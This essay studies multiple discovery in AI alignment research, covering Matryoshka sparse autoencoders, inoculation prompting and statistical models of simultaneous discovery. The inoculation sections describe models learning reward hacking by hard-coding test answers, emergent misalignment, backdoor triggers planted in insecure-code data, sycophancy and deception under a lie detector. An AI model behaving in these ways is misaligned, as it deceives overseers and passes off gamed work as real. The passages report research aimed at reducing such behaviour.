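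The "Lily" example shows the effect if we use two nested dictionaries, one with only the female feature and one with both features. For simplicity, we keep the L1 penalty and apply it to each dictionary. If the female feature is off, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing, so its error is 1² + 1² = 2. The full dictionary adds a penalty of 0.14, for a total of 2.14. If the female feature stays on, the small dictionary gets the first number right, so its error is 1 and its penalty is 0.10. The full dictionary adds a penalty of 0.20, for a total of 1.30. Turning the female feature off therefore raises the total by 0.84, whereas with the full dictionary alone it lowered the penalty by 0.06. Features further down the list can still specialize, because the smaller dictionaries never use them.

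### A week apart, under the same name

Nabeshima posted first, and Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda followed the next week.

| | Nabeshima | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 4 layers, trained on children's stories | Gemma 2 2B, from Google |
| Features | About 25,000 | 36,864 |
| Nested dictionaries | The full one and nine of random size at each step | Five of fixed size, each double the last |
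| Control of sparsity | A penalty that uses logarithms | A limit on the average number of active features |
| Order of features | Re-sorted during training | Left alone |
| Training text | 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) | 500 million tokens |

The method can fairly be described as "train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild its input from several nested dictionaries at once, so that broad features survive", and both posts fit that description. Requiring fixed sizes would exclude Nabeshima's post, but the groups later tested random sizes against fixed ones and got similar results, with fixed sizes slightly ahead on some measures. Nabeshima also became less confident that re-sorting the features helped. The looser description is better here because the details it leaves out made little difference.

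Bussmann's group almost certainly didn't get the method from Nabeshima's post. A reply under the post, evidently from Bussmann, mentioned very similar work due out the following week and already included a result for Gemma 2 2B on an absorption test designed by Chanin's group.

The two posts share a name because both groups took it, along with the nested loss, from Matryoshka representation learning, a method that Aditya Kusupati and colleagues published in 2022. Kusupati's group trained models to describe an input with a list of numbers whose first few entries also work as a shorter description. They wanted to save computing power and had no particular interest in interpretability.

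Both groups also took the problem of absorption from Chanin and colleagues, and Nabeshima cited earlier work by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda on features that combine several concepts. Bussmann's group credited Tom White with first suggesting that they apply Matryoshka representations to sparse autoencoders. Nabeshima could also have reached the idea through nested dropout, a 2014 method for learning features in order of importance.

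Two groups worked in parallel from a shared source, Kusupati's paper. Its method wasn't routine for sparse autoencoders, and neither group seems to have known about the other until it had its own results. The idea was probably close to being found anyway, because although Kusupati's method had been public for two years, both groups applied it to absorption within three months of Chanin's paper.

### The joint paper and the version for images

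The reply under Nabeshima's post was an offer to collaborate, or at least to avoid duplicating work, and Nabeshima suggested a call. By March 2025, Bussmann and Nabeshima had written a paper with Nanda and Adam Karvonen. They were joint first authors and tossed a coin to decide whose name came first. The paper appeared in July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

For the main experiment, they trained Matryoshka autoencoders with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with ordinary ones that had the same limit on active features. With an average of 40 features active, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka version and 0.49 for the ordinary one. The Matryoshka version needed one feature on average to detect a word's first letter, while the ordinary one needed three. As the dictionaries grew, the Matryoshka version improved or held steady on almost every measure,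 while other designs often got worse.

The Matryoshka autoencoder explained 70% of the variation in the model's activations, compared with 72% for the ordinary one, and took about 50% longer to train. On small models that play chess and Othello, where researchers know which features to look for, it did no better than other designs.

A joint paper is a generous way to settle credit, but it also hides the coincidence, because anyone counting discoveries from conference papers would count this as one discovery by one team.

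A third group used the same name for something different. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They also started from Kusupati's method, but they nested the number of active features instead of the dictionary. Their autoencoder rebuilds an input from its single strongest feature, then from its strongest two, four, eight and so on:

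$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i$ is the reconstruction from the strongest $k_i$ features and $\alpha_i$ is a weight. The strongest features differ from one input to the next, so no fixed group at the front of the dictionary has to stay general. The aim was different as well. Zaigrajew and colleagues wanted accurate reconstructions from few features, and they got a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 would be a perfect match in direction) with about 80% of the features switched off. They also identified more than 120 concepts, including smiles and beards.

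The two December posts count as the same discovery. The CLIP version also counts if the base description requires only nested sets of features, but not if it requires nested dictionaries. Zaigrajew and colleagues cite the posts but describe their own work as independent. Their paper appeared about two months after the posts, so the evidence for independence is mostly their own word. Their different design supports the claim, though, since a group copying either post would probably have nested the dictionary.

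### Why asking for bad behavior can reduce it

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a set of prompts and replies. The model often learns unwanted behavior from the replies too. If every solution in a set of coding examples cheats by hard-coding the expected test answers, the model may learn to cheat as well as to code. Better examples would fix this, but they can be expensive or impossible to get.

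Inoculation prompting changes each training prompt to ask explicitly for the cheating, and leaves the replies unchanged. When users later give the model ordinary prompts without that instruction, it cheats less than it would have after normal training.

It helps to work out how hard training pushes on the model. Suppose the model either cheats or doesn't, and an internal score $s$ sets the probability of cheating at $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Fine-tuning on an example of cheating minimizes $-\log p$, and the push on the score is

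$$-\frac{d}{ds}\big(-\log p\big) = 1 - p$$

If the model cheats 5% of the time on an ordinary prompt, the push toward cheating is 0.95. If the instruction raises that rate to 90%, the push falls to 0.10, because the model already does what the example shows and training has little left to change. The instruction shouldn't make correct Python more likely, so the model still has to learn that in full.

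This is only a sketch, since real models don't have a separate score for each behavior, but both October groups favor an explanation of this kind. In the discussion under their joint post, *Inoculation prompting*, one researcher described initially thinking that a model that cheats on request stays obedient because it is still following instructions. The researcher later came to think that the instruction mainly stops training from strengthening a "reward hacking persona", a general tendency to act like a model that cheats.

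### What the two papers tested

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began with a simple case. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on math answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, then tested it on unrelated questions. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it answered the test questions in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

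They then studied emergent misalignment, which happens when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in general. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three datasets. The model still learned to write insecure code, which the instruction hadn't mentioned.

In a test of backdoors, 6,000 examples of insecure code had a secret trigger in the prompt and 6,000 examples of secure code didn't. Tan and colleagues protected the model without naming the trigger by stating in every prompt that the model was malicious only when an unusual token appeared. Simply calling the model malicious and evil was much less effective.

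The other paper, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), has the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They concentrated on whether a model could still learn the useful skill. To find a way to choose good instructions, they also measured how strongly each one brought out the bad behavior before training and how well it prevented that behavior afterwards.

| Model | Useful skill | Unwanted behavior | Correlation |
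|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct | Solving coding problems | Passing only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rating restaurant reviews | Assuming that reviews mentioning ambiance are positive | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Finding common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2 7B | Writing persuasive replies | Harassment | 0.69 |

An instruction that brings out the behavior strongly is usually a good choice, but not always. With Gemma, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The rule failed completely when the researchers trained Qwen 2 on coding, because none of the instructions made that model cheat before training. Some instructions still worked, and two of the four main ones left the model better at coding than before training, even though every training example showed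 cheating.

Inoculation prompting also made two of the six tested models more likely to misbehave when asked to. In early experiments on coding and on the persuasive replies, longer training weakened the protection.

The two groups' results on mixed data partly conflicted. Wichers and colleagues used the same cheating instruction on every example when only half of the coding solutions cheated, and it still worked well. Tan and colleagues needed an instruction that was true of the whole dataset in their backdoor test. The conflict was noticeable only because the groups ran different experiments.

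### When the groups found out

According to the joint post, the groups learned about each other too late for a merger to make sense. They agreed to use the name from Tan's group and to release their papers together. The post says everyone involved cared more about the work's impact than about personal credit.

The groups arranged to release their papers on the same day with the same name, so these usual pieces of evidence don't show when each group had the idea. The only evidence about the timing is the word "late", and no one has published a dated draft or email.

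The two techniques are similar enough to count as one method. Both groups fine-tuned a model on flawed replies, asked for the flaw in the training prompts, and removed the request after training. A minor difference is that Tan's group usually put the instruction in the system prompt, which sets a model's general behavior, while Wichers's group put it in the user's message.

The sources make it less clear that inoculation prompting was discovered independently. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and others published the paper that named emergent misalignment. They had found that training a model on insecure code didn't make it misaligned if the training prompts asked for the code for educational purposes. Tan and Warncke then worked on inoculation prompting, and their group now explains the earlier finding as a case of it. Wichers and colleagues also cite the February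 paper, but it isn't certain that they got the idea from it.

The groups also had some contact. Tan's group thanks Samuel Marks, one of the advisers on the Wichers paper, for feedback and discussions, but doesn't say when these took place. The groups probably developed the method in parallel from a shared source. They knew about each other before they published, so the finished papers belong in the lower grade, informed by contact.

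### Two close relatives

Preventative steering uses the same logic with a vector instead of a sentence. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in July 2025 in *Persona vectors*. They find a direction for a trait such as sycophancy by subtracting average activations, as in ordinary steering, and then push the model towards the trait during fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the model then doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data. Suppose fitting the training replies takes three units of sycophancy. If the researchers add those units themselves, the weights don't have to change to supply them, and the units disappear when the researchers stop steering.

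According to Tan's group, Chen and colleagues had also tried "preventative prompting", which suggests that they tested a prompt-based version before October. This affects the count more than the gap between the October papers does. Chen's group had the discovery by July if it is the general idea of bringing out a bad trait during training so that the model doesn't learn it, but the October groups share it if it is the particular use of prompts that they studied in detail.

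The other related method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and training strengthens the answers that score well. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, collect a model's answers to a prompt such as "be honest to the user". They then train the model as if it had given those answers to a prompt that tells it to lie. The model learns to behave well even when it is allowed to misbehave.

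Recontextualization reduced deception when the scoring system relied on a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. It wasn't needed with a detector that caught 95%, because ordinary training cut the deception rate from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization cut it only to 6.0%.

Azarbal and colleagues describe their work as concurrent with inoculation prompting, but they are hard to treat as a separate group. Nevan Wichers is an author of both papers, and Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz co-authored the Wichers paper and advised on it. Azarbal and colleagues also thank four other members of the Wichers team for sharing ideas. Their paper was clearly informed by this contact, so counting it as another independent discovery would be a mistake.

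### What the agreement missed

In February 2026, two members of Tan's group pointed out a problem that affected both papers. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) showed that what a model learns can become tied to any fixed phrase in its training prompts. The behavior then weakens when the phrase is removed, even if the phrase is unrelated to it. They call this conditionalization. In one experiment, the phrase was "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise".

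The researchers repeated experiments from both papers in seven settings. In most of them, irrelevant phrases suppressed some of what the model had learned. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the useful trait along with the bad one. When they reworded the inoculation prompt thousands of ways, so that the model couldn't tie its behavior to one phrase, the useful trait usually recovered, but the bad trait often came back too.

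Both October groups had checked for something like this, Wichers and colleagues with unrelated instructions and Tan and colleagues with a placebo. These controls worked much less well than real inoculation. Riché and Warncke don't dispute that inoculation is real, but they argue that part of the measured effect comes from the change of prompt, and that its size depends heavily on the experiment. In the test with Spanish and capitals, for example, irrelevant phrases made the model show both traits more on unrelated questions.

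Agreement between the two papers couldn't settle this, because both groups usually trained with a fixed instruction and then tested without it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) later reported a related weakness, that GPT-4.1 still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts after inoculation against emergent misalignment. Tan's group had already found that other prompts could bring the behavior back. The title of their October preprint uses "suppress" for the method's effect on traits, while the title of the conference version, *Inoculation Prompting*, uses the weaker "reduce trait expression".

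*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, however, reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2 or 0.3% in three models, and that such prompts did better than placebos. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that in a rebuilt version of the common divisor test, the method rarely got models to correct a user's mistake.

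### Different disciplines, or one community?

The papers list many mentors, funders and training programs but contain little information about what anyone studied. Most of the people involved belonged to one fairly small community.

Nanda mentored Bussmann and Leask, who worked on Matryoshka SAEs in an extension of MATS, the training program Cunningham had attended. Nabeshima had a separate grant but thanked Logan Riggs, who worked on the September 2023 autoencoder paper, and Adly Templeton, who worked on Anthropic's October paper. Azarbal's team was also at MATS, under Alex Cloud and Alex Turner, whose steering work had come out of the same program.

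The two inoculation groups had different employers but were linked through co-authors. Tan's group worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit, and some members also had ties to University College London, McGill University and the UK AI Security Institute. Wichers and colleagues list Anthropic's fellowship program, MATS, Constellation, Redwood Research and Anthropic as affiliations. Henry Sleight, who advised Wichers's group, had co-written the persona vectors paper with Owain Evans. Evans had also co-written the emergent misalignment paper with Tan and Warncke. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* came out of the same Anthropic fellowship as the Wichers paper.

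The Warsaw group that worked on CLIP comes closest to being an outsider. Its members were at two Polish universities, and most of the earlier work they discuss is about explaining image models. But they worked in machine learning and took the central idea from the same machine learning paper as the others.

Neither method seems to have required training in a field other than machine learning, such as neuroscience. Kusupati and colleagues had already published the nested loss, and an inoculation prompt is a sentence in plain English. But none of the discoverers clearly came from outside machine learning, so we can't tell whether an outsider could have made these discoveries.

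The close ties also help explain why the record is so good. Tan's and Wichers's groups had colleagues in common, so they could agree on a name before they published. Two groups from distant disciplines would probably have learned of each other only after both papers were published.

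## How common multiple discovery is, and which cases get noticed

Between 2022 and 2025, two or more groups reached much the same result in work on sparse autoencoders, steering, task vectors, nested autoencoders and inoculation prompting. Five near-simultaneous discoveries would be very surprising in a field that had invented ten methods, but not in one that had invented five hundred. These cases can't show how common multiple discovery is, since people wrote about them largely because they were coincidences. For that we need a base rate, the share of all discoveries that more than one group makes.

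### A century of lists

Scholars have mostly studied multiple discovery by collecting examples. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person. Merton's list had 264 cases, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton collected 1,434 over a decade of searching by hand. According to Merton, many people had also come upon the idea of multiple discovery independently, including Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein.

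Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists like these show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often it happens, because nobody compiled them by surveying all ideas.

### The Poisson model

One way around the problem is to estimate the missing cases with a model. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each grabbing at random for one of a thousand apples. Each apple is an idea that someone could find, and several people can grab the same one. The chance that everybody misses a particular apple is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 37%. More generally, the chance that exactly $k$ people find an idea is

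$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

where $\mu$ is the average number of discoverers per idea and $e$ is about 2.718. This is the Poisson distribution, which describes many independent attempts that each have a small chance of success.

If $\mu$ is 1, 37% of the ideas have no discoverer, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. Multiples therefore make up 26 of every 63 discovered ideas, or about 42%.

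Merton's 1961 paper gives the number of discoverers in each of his 264 cases. The model matches most of the list surprisingly well:

| Number of discoverers | Merton's list | Poisson model with an average of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The match makes the model look better supported than it is. Merton listed only multiples, so the table has no rows for ideas that only one person or nobody found. Those counts matter most for whether discoveries are inevitable, and they come entirely from the formula. The model is also badly wrong in the bottom row, where it predicts less than one discovery with six or more discoverers and Merton had eleven.

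### Why a few ideas have so many discoverers

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same long tail in four datasets, with far more ideas that had many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. The datasets were Merton's list, Simonton's list, 880 cases from a database of protein structures, and 624 breakthroughs that a language model helped identify among journal papers.

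The number of discoverers per idea has a long tail if some ideas are much easier to find or more tempting to pursue than others. Suppose half of all findable ideas attract 0.1 discoverers on average and the other half attract 1.9. The overall average is still 1, but ideas with five or more discoverers become about six times as common as in the simple model. The share of ideas that nobody finds rises from 37% to 53%.

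The same curve also appears if discoverers influence each other or share a source. In the analogy, the apple pickers are blindfolded and act alone, but a paper such as *Toy Models of Superposition* can lead several research groups to work on the same problem at once, which raises all their chances of solving it. We can't tell from the curve's shape which explanation is right, and probably both are.

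There is some separate evidence for shared sources. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and scientists largely stopped citing the other side's recent work. The titles of papers from the two sides became less alike every year until the war ended. If ideas were simply in the air, the two sides should have kept finding the same things. (Wartime needs may explain some of the change.)

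Li and colleagues conclude that the long tail contradicts Merton's mathematics but supports his main claim, that discoveries are inevitable. The long tail doesn't support that claim, because it shows only that some ideas had many discoverers. In the example above, it also came with more ideas that nobody found.

### Finding multiples in citation records

Hand-made lists depend on what historians happened to read, so Li and colleagues also searched about 40 million journal articles automatically. They used the disruption index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the older work it built on:

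$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_j$ is the number that cite both, and $N_k$ is the number that cite only the references. If 80 papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 300 cite only the older work, $D$ is (80 − 20)/400, or 0.15. Li and colleagues took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a $D$ above 0.2, and grouped those that shared a most-cited reference. They treat papers that displaced the same reference as multiple discoveries.

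That definition is generous. Li and colleagues compare displacement to light bulbs replacing candles, but gas lamps also replaced candles, and nobody would call the gas lamp and the light bulb one discovery. Their main evidence is that a high-scoring paper shared a field with its most-cited reference 62% of the time, when chance would give 1.5%. But there were only 292 fields, one of which covered all of molecular biology. The test also compares each paper with its most-cited reference, when the question is whether papers that share that reference resemble each other.

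Citation patterns don't establish independence either. The paper's examples include the structure of DNA, which it says Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently in 1953, the same year as James Watson and Francis Crick's paper. Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results, so at best this case was informed by contact.

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, explain how the index can hide even the clearest multiples. Suppose two papers announce the same discovery, and a hundred later papers cite both of them and nothing older. Each paper scores 1, the maximum. If the first paper adds a citation to the second, all hundred later papers cite both the first paper and one of its references, so the first paper's score drops to −1.

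Peter Higgs proposed in 1964 how particles get their mass. François Englert and Robert Brout had independently proposed much the same thing, and Higgs cited them. That one citation lowers his paper's score from 0.28 to −0.27, so a search that requires a score above 0.2 would miss it. Such a search would be a poor way to study alignment, where rival groups usually cite each other and much of the work appears in conference papers and blog posts, which Li and colleagues' data leave out.

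### What the embedding study counted

Kim and colleagues built a replacement using the technique that produces word embeddings. An algorithm follows random paths through the citation network and learns two vectors for each paper, one representing the earlier work it cites and the other representing the later work that cites it. Two papers that later researchers use in the same way get similar second vectors.

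The team applied this to about 330,000 physics papers and looked for pairs from the same year whose second vectors were closest to each other. They found 18,417 pairs, too many to check by hand, so they checked only papers with more than 300 citations. They judged 64 of those 80 papers to be simultaneous discoveries.

That apparent 80% success rate depends on an unusual meaning of "simultaneous". For 30 of the 64, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. Only the other 34 came from different groups working independently, and because each needs a partner, they represent roughly half that many discoveries. The evidence for independence was usually a remark by the authors, such as one group's statement that it had recently become aware of similar work by another. Such remarks are useful, but they don't show whether the groups had heard the same talk or had a mutual friend.

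The study shows that citation data can produce a good list of candidates for historians to examine. It doesn't give a base rate, because the team began with pairs that already looked like twins and checked only the famous ones.

### Rates from fuller records

Structural biology comes closest to having a complete record of multiple discovery. Researchers who work out a protein's structure deposit it in a shared database, usually in confidence, before they publish. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore see when two teams had worked on the same protein, including teams that didn't finish first. According to Clancy, they found that 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017 had more than one discoverer.

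Other fields give similar or lower figures. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. In evolutionary medicine, more than one paper introduced the same lasting technical term in the same year 5.6% of the time, though this counts some authors twice. For US patents, Clancy divides the number of official disputes over who invented something first by the number of patents and gets 0.02%.

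These rates are far below 42%. To get 2.9% from the Poisson model, there must be an average of about 0.06 discoverers per idea instead of 1. Part of the gap comes from timing, because Merton's list includes discoveries made years apart, while these studies mostly count ties. But most of it probably comes from fame. Merton's list contains ideas important enough for historians to write about, and important ideas attract more people.

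Hill and Stein's data support this. They predicted how many citations each protein would bring, using only information available before work on it began, and found that more teams worked on proteins with higher predictions. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins with several discoverers averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

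Clancy uses these rates to estimate roughly what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea stays at 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that it will still be unpublished after 20 years. For important ideas, Clancy guesses a rate of 10% a year, which lowers the chance of the idea remaining unpublished to 12%. The yearly rate surely changes, since new tools can make an old idea easy, so these numbers give only a sense of scale.

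By this reasoning, the ideas most at risk are those whose importance nobody can see in advance. Sparse autoencoders for language models were not in that group by the end of 2022, because Anthropic had just described the problem and explained why it mattered. We should expect nearly simultaneous discoveries in that situation, but we can learn little from them about methods that nobody has asked for. Steering may have been one of those methods, since its ingredients were public for years before anyone combined them.

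### Which coincidences people see

Some multiple discoveries are never recorded, because a group that learns another has published first may drop the project without writing a paper. Patent records give a hint of how often publication prevents duplicate work. Around 2000, the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of when it granted the patent. Later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15%. A count of patents leaves out the inventors who gave up or never started.

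Friendly settlements can also hide multiple discoveries, as the joint paper on nested autoencoders did. Quarrels over priority are better documented. Merton noticed that biographies that say a scientist cared nothing for priority often describe a priority fight a few pages later. For example, one biographer called the surgeon William Halsted "indifferent to matters of priority", then about twenty pages later quoted a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine as an anesthetic by five or six years.

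Other biases make multiples look more common than they are. A list of multiples leaves out singletons by design, and few people have tried to compile a list of singletons. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026), an encyclopedia-style article, reports that critics think the theory of multiples doesn't account for singletons at all and neglects, among other things, the education, focus and passion of individual discoverers.

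Busy fields also produce more coincidences. Ten research groups make 45 possible pairs, but a hundred groups make 4,950, so the number of coincidences can grow even if no single group becomes more likely to have a rival. Shu and Pan (2023), in *The survival of scientific stylization*, measured how far each of 58 million papers was from the five most similar papers in its field and year. The average distance fell from 0.613 in the 1960s to 0.427 in the 2010s. They see this as a decline in distinctive research. Some of the drop must come from crowding, because a paper's nearest neighbors get closer as a field fills up, even if researchers' tastes stay the same.

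Alignment has both kinds of bias. The field has grown quickly, and its researchers read each other's posts within days, so they notice coincidences that researchers in a larger field would miss. But reading posts so quickly also lets a group find out early that it has a rival and change course.

### The case for studying singletons

In *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* (2024), Wentworth argues that multiple discoveries are useful for learning which parts of history were predictable, but that researchers who want to make a difference should study discoveries nobody else was close to making, since someone would soon have made the others anyway.

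This is good advice if we can recognize such discoveries, but the objection is that doing so is difficult. Once a discovery is public, the people most able to make it again read about it and stop trying. Mendel's laws are the standard exception. Almost nobody used them from 1866 until three botanists reported similar results in 1900, so we can see that the field took 34 years to find them again. (Historians still argue about whether one of the three had read Mendel first.) But a paper that almost everyone ignored can't have sped up the field much. The singletons that are easiest to confirm therefore tend to be the ones that made the least difference at the time.

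The Cold War offers a better test, because mathematicians in the Soviet Union could build on discoveries that Americans hadn't heard of. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. We can't estimate a rate from one anecdote, but it does show that a useful discovery can be within reach and still go decades without a second discoverer.

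Discoveries that appear to be one person's work often turn out to have been made by others too. Ball (2016), a science writer, points out that several other people in the early twentieth century imagined something similar to Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. The theory looks like one person's discovery because Wegener was a meteorologist and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s.

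People can also mistake connected work for independent discovery. Einstein and the mathematician David Hilbert reached the equations of general relativity within days of each other in November 1915, but Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory that summer and was working from Einstein's ideas. He might not have pursued the equations without them.

### What a fair count of alignment methods would need

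Nobody seems to have published a base rate for alignment methods.

A fair count of multiple discoveries would begin with a list of methods, drawn up before anyone looked for duplicates. It could include every new method from a fixed period, say 2022 to 2025, in conference papers, preprints, company reports and posts on the forums where alignment researchers often publish first. Someone would then pick a few hundred at random and write a base description of each without knowing about any independent versions of it.

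The researchers would have to search for rivals within a set period before and after each method appeared. They couldn't rely on names, because one name can have two meanings, as "task vector" does. They would also need to ask about abandoned projects, and mentors and funders could help because they see proposals that never become papers. Alignment has no equivalent of the protein database, but dated code and drafts could provide some of the same evidence. The researchers would then need to grade each match for independence, since a count that mixed independent discoveries with those from shared sources wouldn't help decide which training was necessary.

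If the true rate of multiple discovery were 3%, a random sample of 200 methods would contain about six multiples and give a likely range of roughly 1 to 6%. That would rule out the Poisson model's 42%, but six multiples are too few to compare physicists, neuroscientists and computer scientists. The sample should also include extra methods that looked important before anyone had made them work, since those are the most likely to have several discoverers. Citations are a poor measure of this early importance, because they come afterwards and may partly result from the attention that simultaneous discovery attracts.

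## When several discoverers show that a discipline was not necessary

One group is enough to show that a method didn't need a particular discipline. If the group had reached the method by a certain date, and nothing it used along the way came from the discipline, then the discipline was not necessary for the method by that date.

The argument is valid because a discipline is necessary only if every route to the discovery available by that date includes it, so one real route without it is a counterexample. Having several discoverers only makes it more likely that one of them managed without the discipline. Showing that both premises are true is harder.

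### What the premises require

A route is complete if it ends in a method that fits the base description. The 2018 work on word embeddings by Anant Subramanian and colleagues followed a complete route if the description is "use a sparse autoencoder to find interpretable directions in a network's representations". In that case, it is some evidence that finding the method didn't require training as a neuroscientist. If the description requires the inner layers of a language model, the route is incomplete and doesn't provide that evidence.

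The second premise needs a starting point, because nearly everything in AI derives partly from neuroscience. Artificial neural networks go back to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician. If we trace every idea back that far, neuroscience contributed to every method that involves a neural network, and the answer is fixed before we examine any particular case. It is more useful to count only what the discipline added beyond what was already routine in the field when the work began.

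Besides results and techniques, a discipline can supply the problem, a piece of advice, or a reason to believe an approach will work. Suppose neuroscientists publish a method in January and a team of statisticians rebuilds it in June with different mathematics. The statisticians may still have depended on neuroscience, because they might not have tried if they hadn't known it could be done.

### A discipline inside a shared source

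Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both depended on political economy, a discipline that neither had trained in. The political economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that human populations tend to grow much faster than their resources. According to the Linda Hall Library's *Malthus, Thomas Robert (1766-1834)*, Darwin read Malthus in 1838, when he had already concluded that species change but didn't know why. Darwin saw that animals also produce far more young than can survive, and that the few survivors pass on their variations.

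Wallace had read the same essay about twelve years before he thought of natural selection. He wrote in his autobiography, quoted in Darwin Then and Now's *Parallel Natural Selection Theories*, that without Malthus he would "probably not have hit upon" the theory. Both men had also read Charles Lyell's *Principles of Geology*, which Wallace Online's *Alfred Russel Wallace. A biographical sketch* lists among Wallace's influences, along with Darwin's travel journal.

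Two diagrams show why this matters. The first has "political economy" at the top left, "animal breeding" at the top right, and "natural selection" at the bottom. An arrow runs from each discipline to a different discoverer, and another from each discoverer to "natural selection". The two routes are separate, so if we erase political economy, the route on the right still reaches the bottom.

The second diagram has a single ancestor, "political economy", at the top, with arrows to both discoverers. If we erase that ancestor, both discoverers lose something they used. Adding more discoverers under the same ancestor would make no difference.

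The history of natural selection looks like the second diagram. It is good evidence that the discoverers didn't need to be economists, since Darwin had studied medicine and then prepared for the Church, and Wallace had worked as a land surveyor. But it can't show whether biology could have done without economics. Wallace's "probably" is a guess about his own mind, and a naturalist who hadn't read Malthus could still have noticed how many young animals die.

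The citation study by Li and colleagues has this problem built into its method, because the papers in each multiple must share a most-cited reference and so have a common ancestor. One of their examples is Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who both built on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorems. Church's work is evidence that logic could have advanced without Turing, and Turing's that it could have advanced without Church, but we can't learn from either what would have happened without Gödel.

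### Causes that were not necessary

A discipline can cause a discovery without being necessary for it. In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) gave the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. But those other conditions would not have produced the fire without the short circuit. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

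Disciplines often contribute to discoveries in this way. Let $D$ be a discipline, $X$ everything else that one group needed, and $Y$ another group's complete route, which doesn't include $D$. The method appears if

$$(D \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y$$

The first group would have failed without $D$, but the method would have appeared anyway because of $Y$. If $D$ is in a source that both groups used, the formula becomes

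$$(D \text{ and } X) \text{ or } (D \text{ and } Y) \;=\; D \text{ and } (X \text{ or } Y)$$

Now $X$ and $Y$ can replace each other, but nothing in the formula can replace $D$.

Mackie has an example of this too, in which a cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured during a match. He can't bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, so neither was necessary for the defeat, but the injury was necessary, because it caused both. Mackie calls such a factor "necessary *post factum*", meaning that it was part of every sufficient condition present on that occasion. Malthus's work was necessary in this sense for the discovery of natural selection. It is harder to tell whether a discipline was necessary for making a discovery by a stated date, because we also have to consider routes that nobody had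 completed but somebody might have completed in time.

Philosophers call it pre-emption when one cause prevents another from producing the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the standard example, in which two assassins aim at a dictator and the second holds fire on seeing the first shoot. The first assassin killed the dictator, who would have died anyway. A research group that drops a project when a rival publishes is in the second assassin's position. So if everyone who found a method had trained in physics, that is only weak evidence that physics was necessary, because groups without that training may have stopped when they read the paper.

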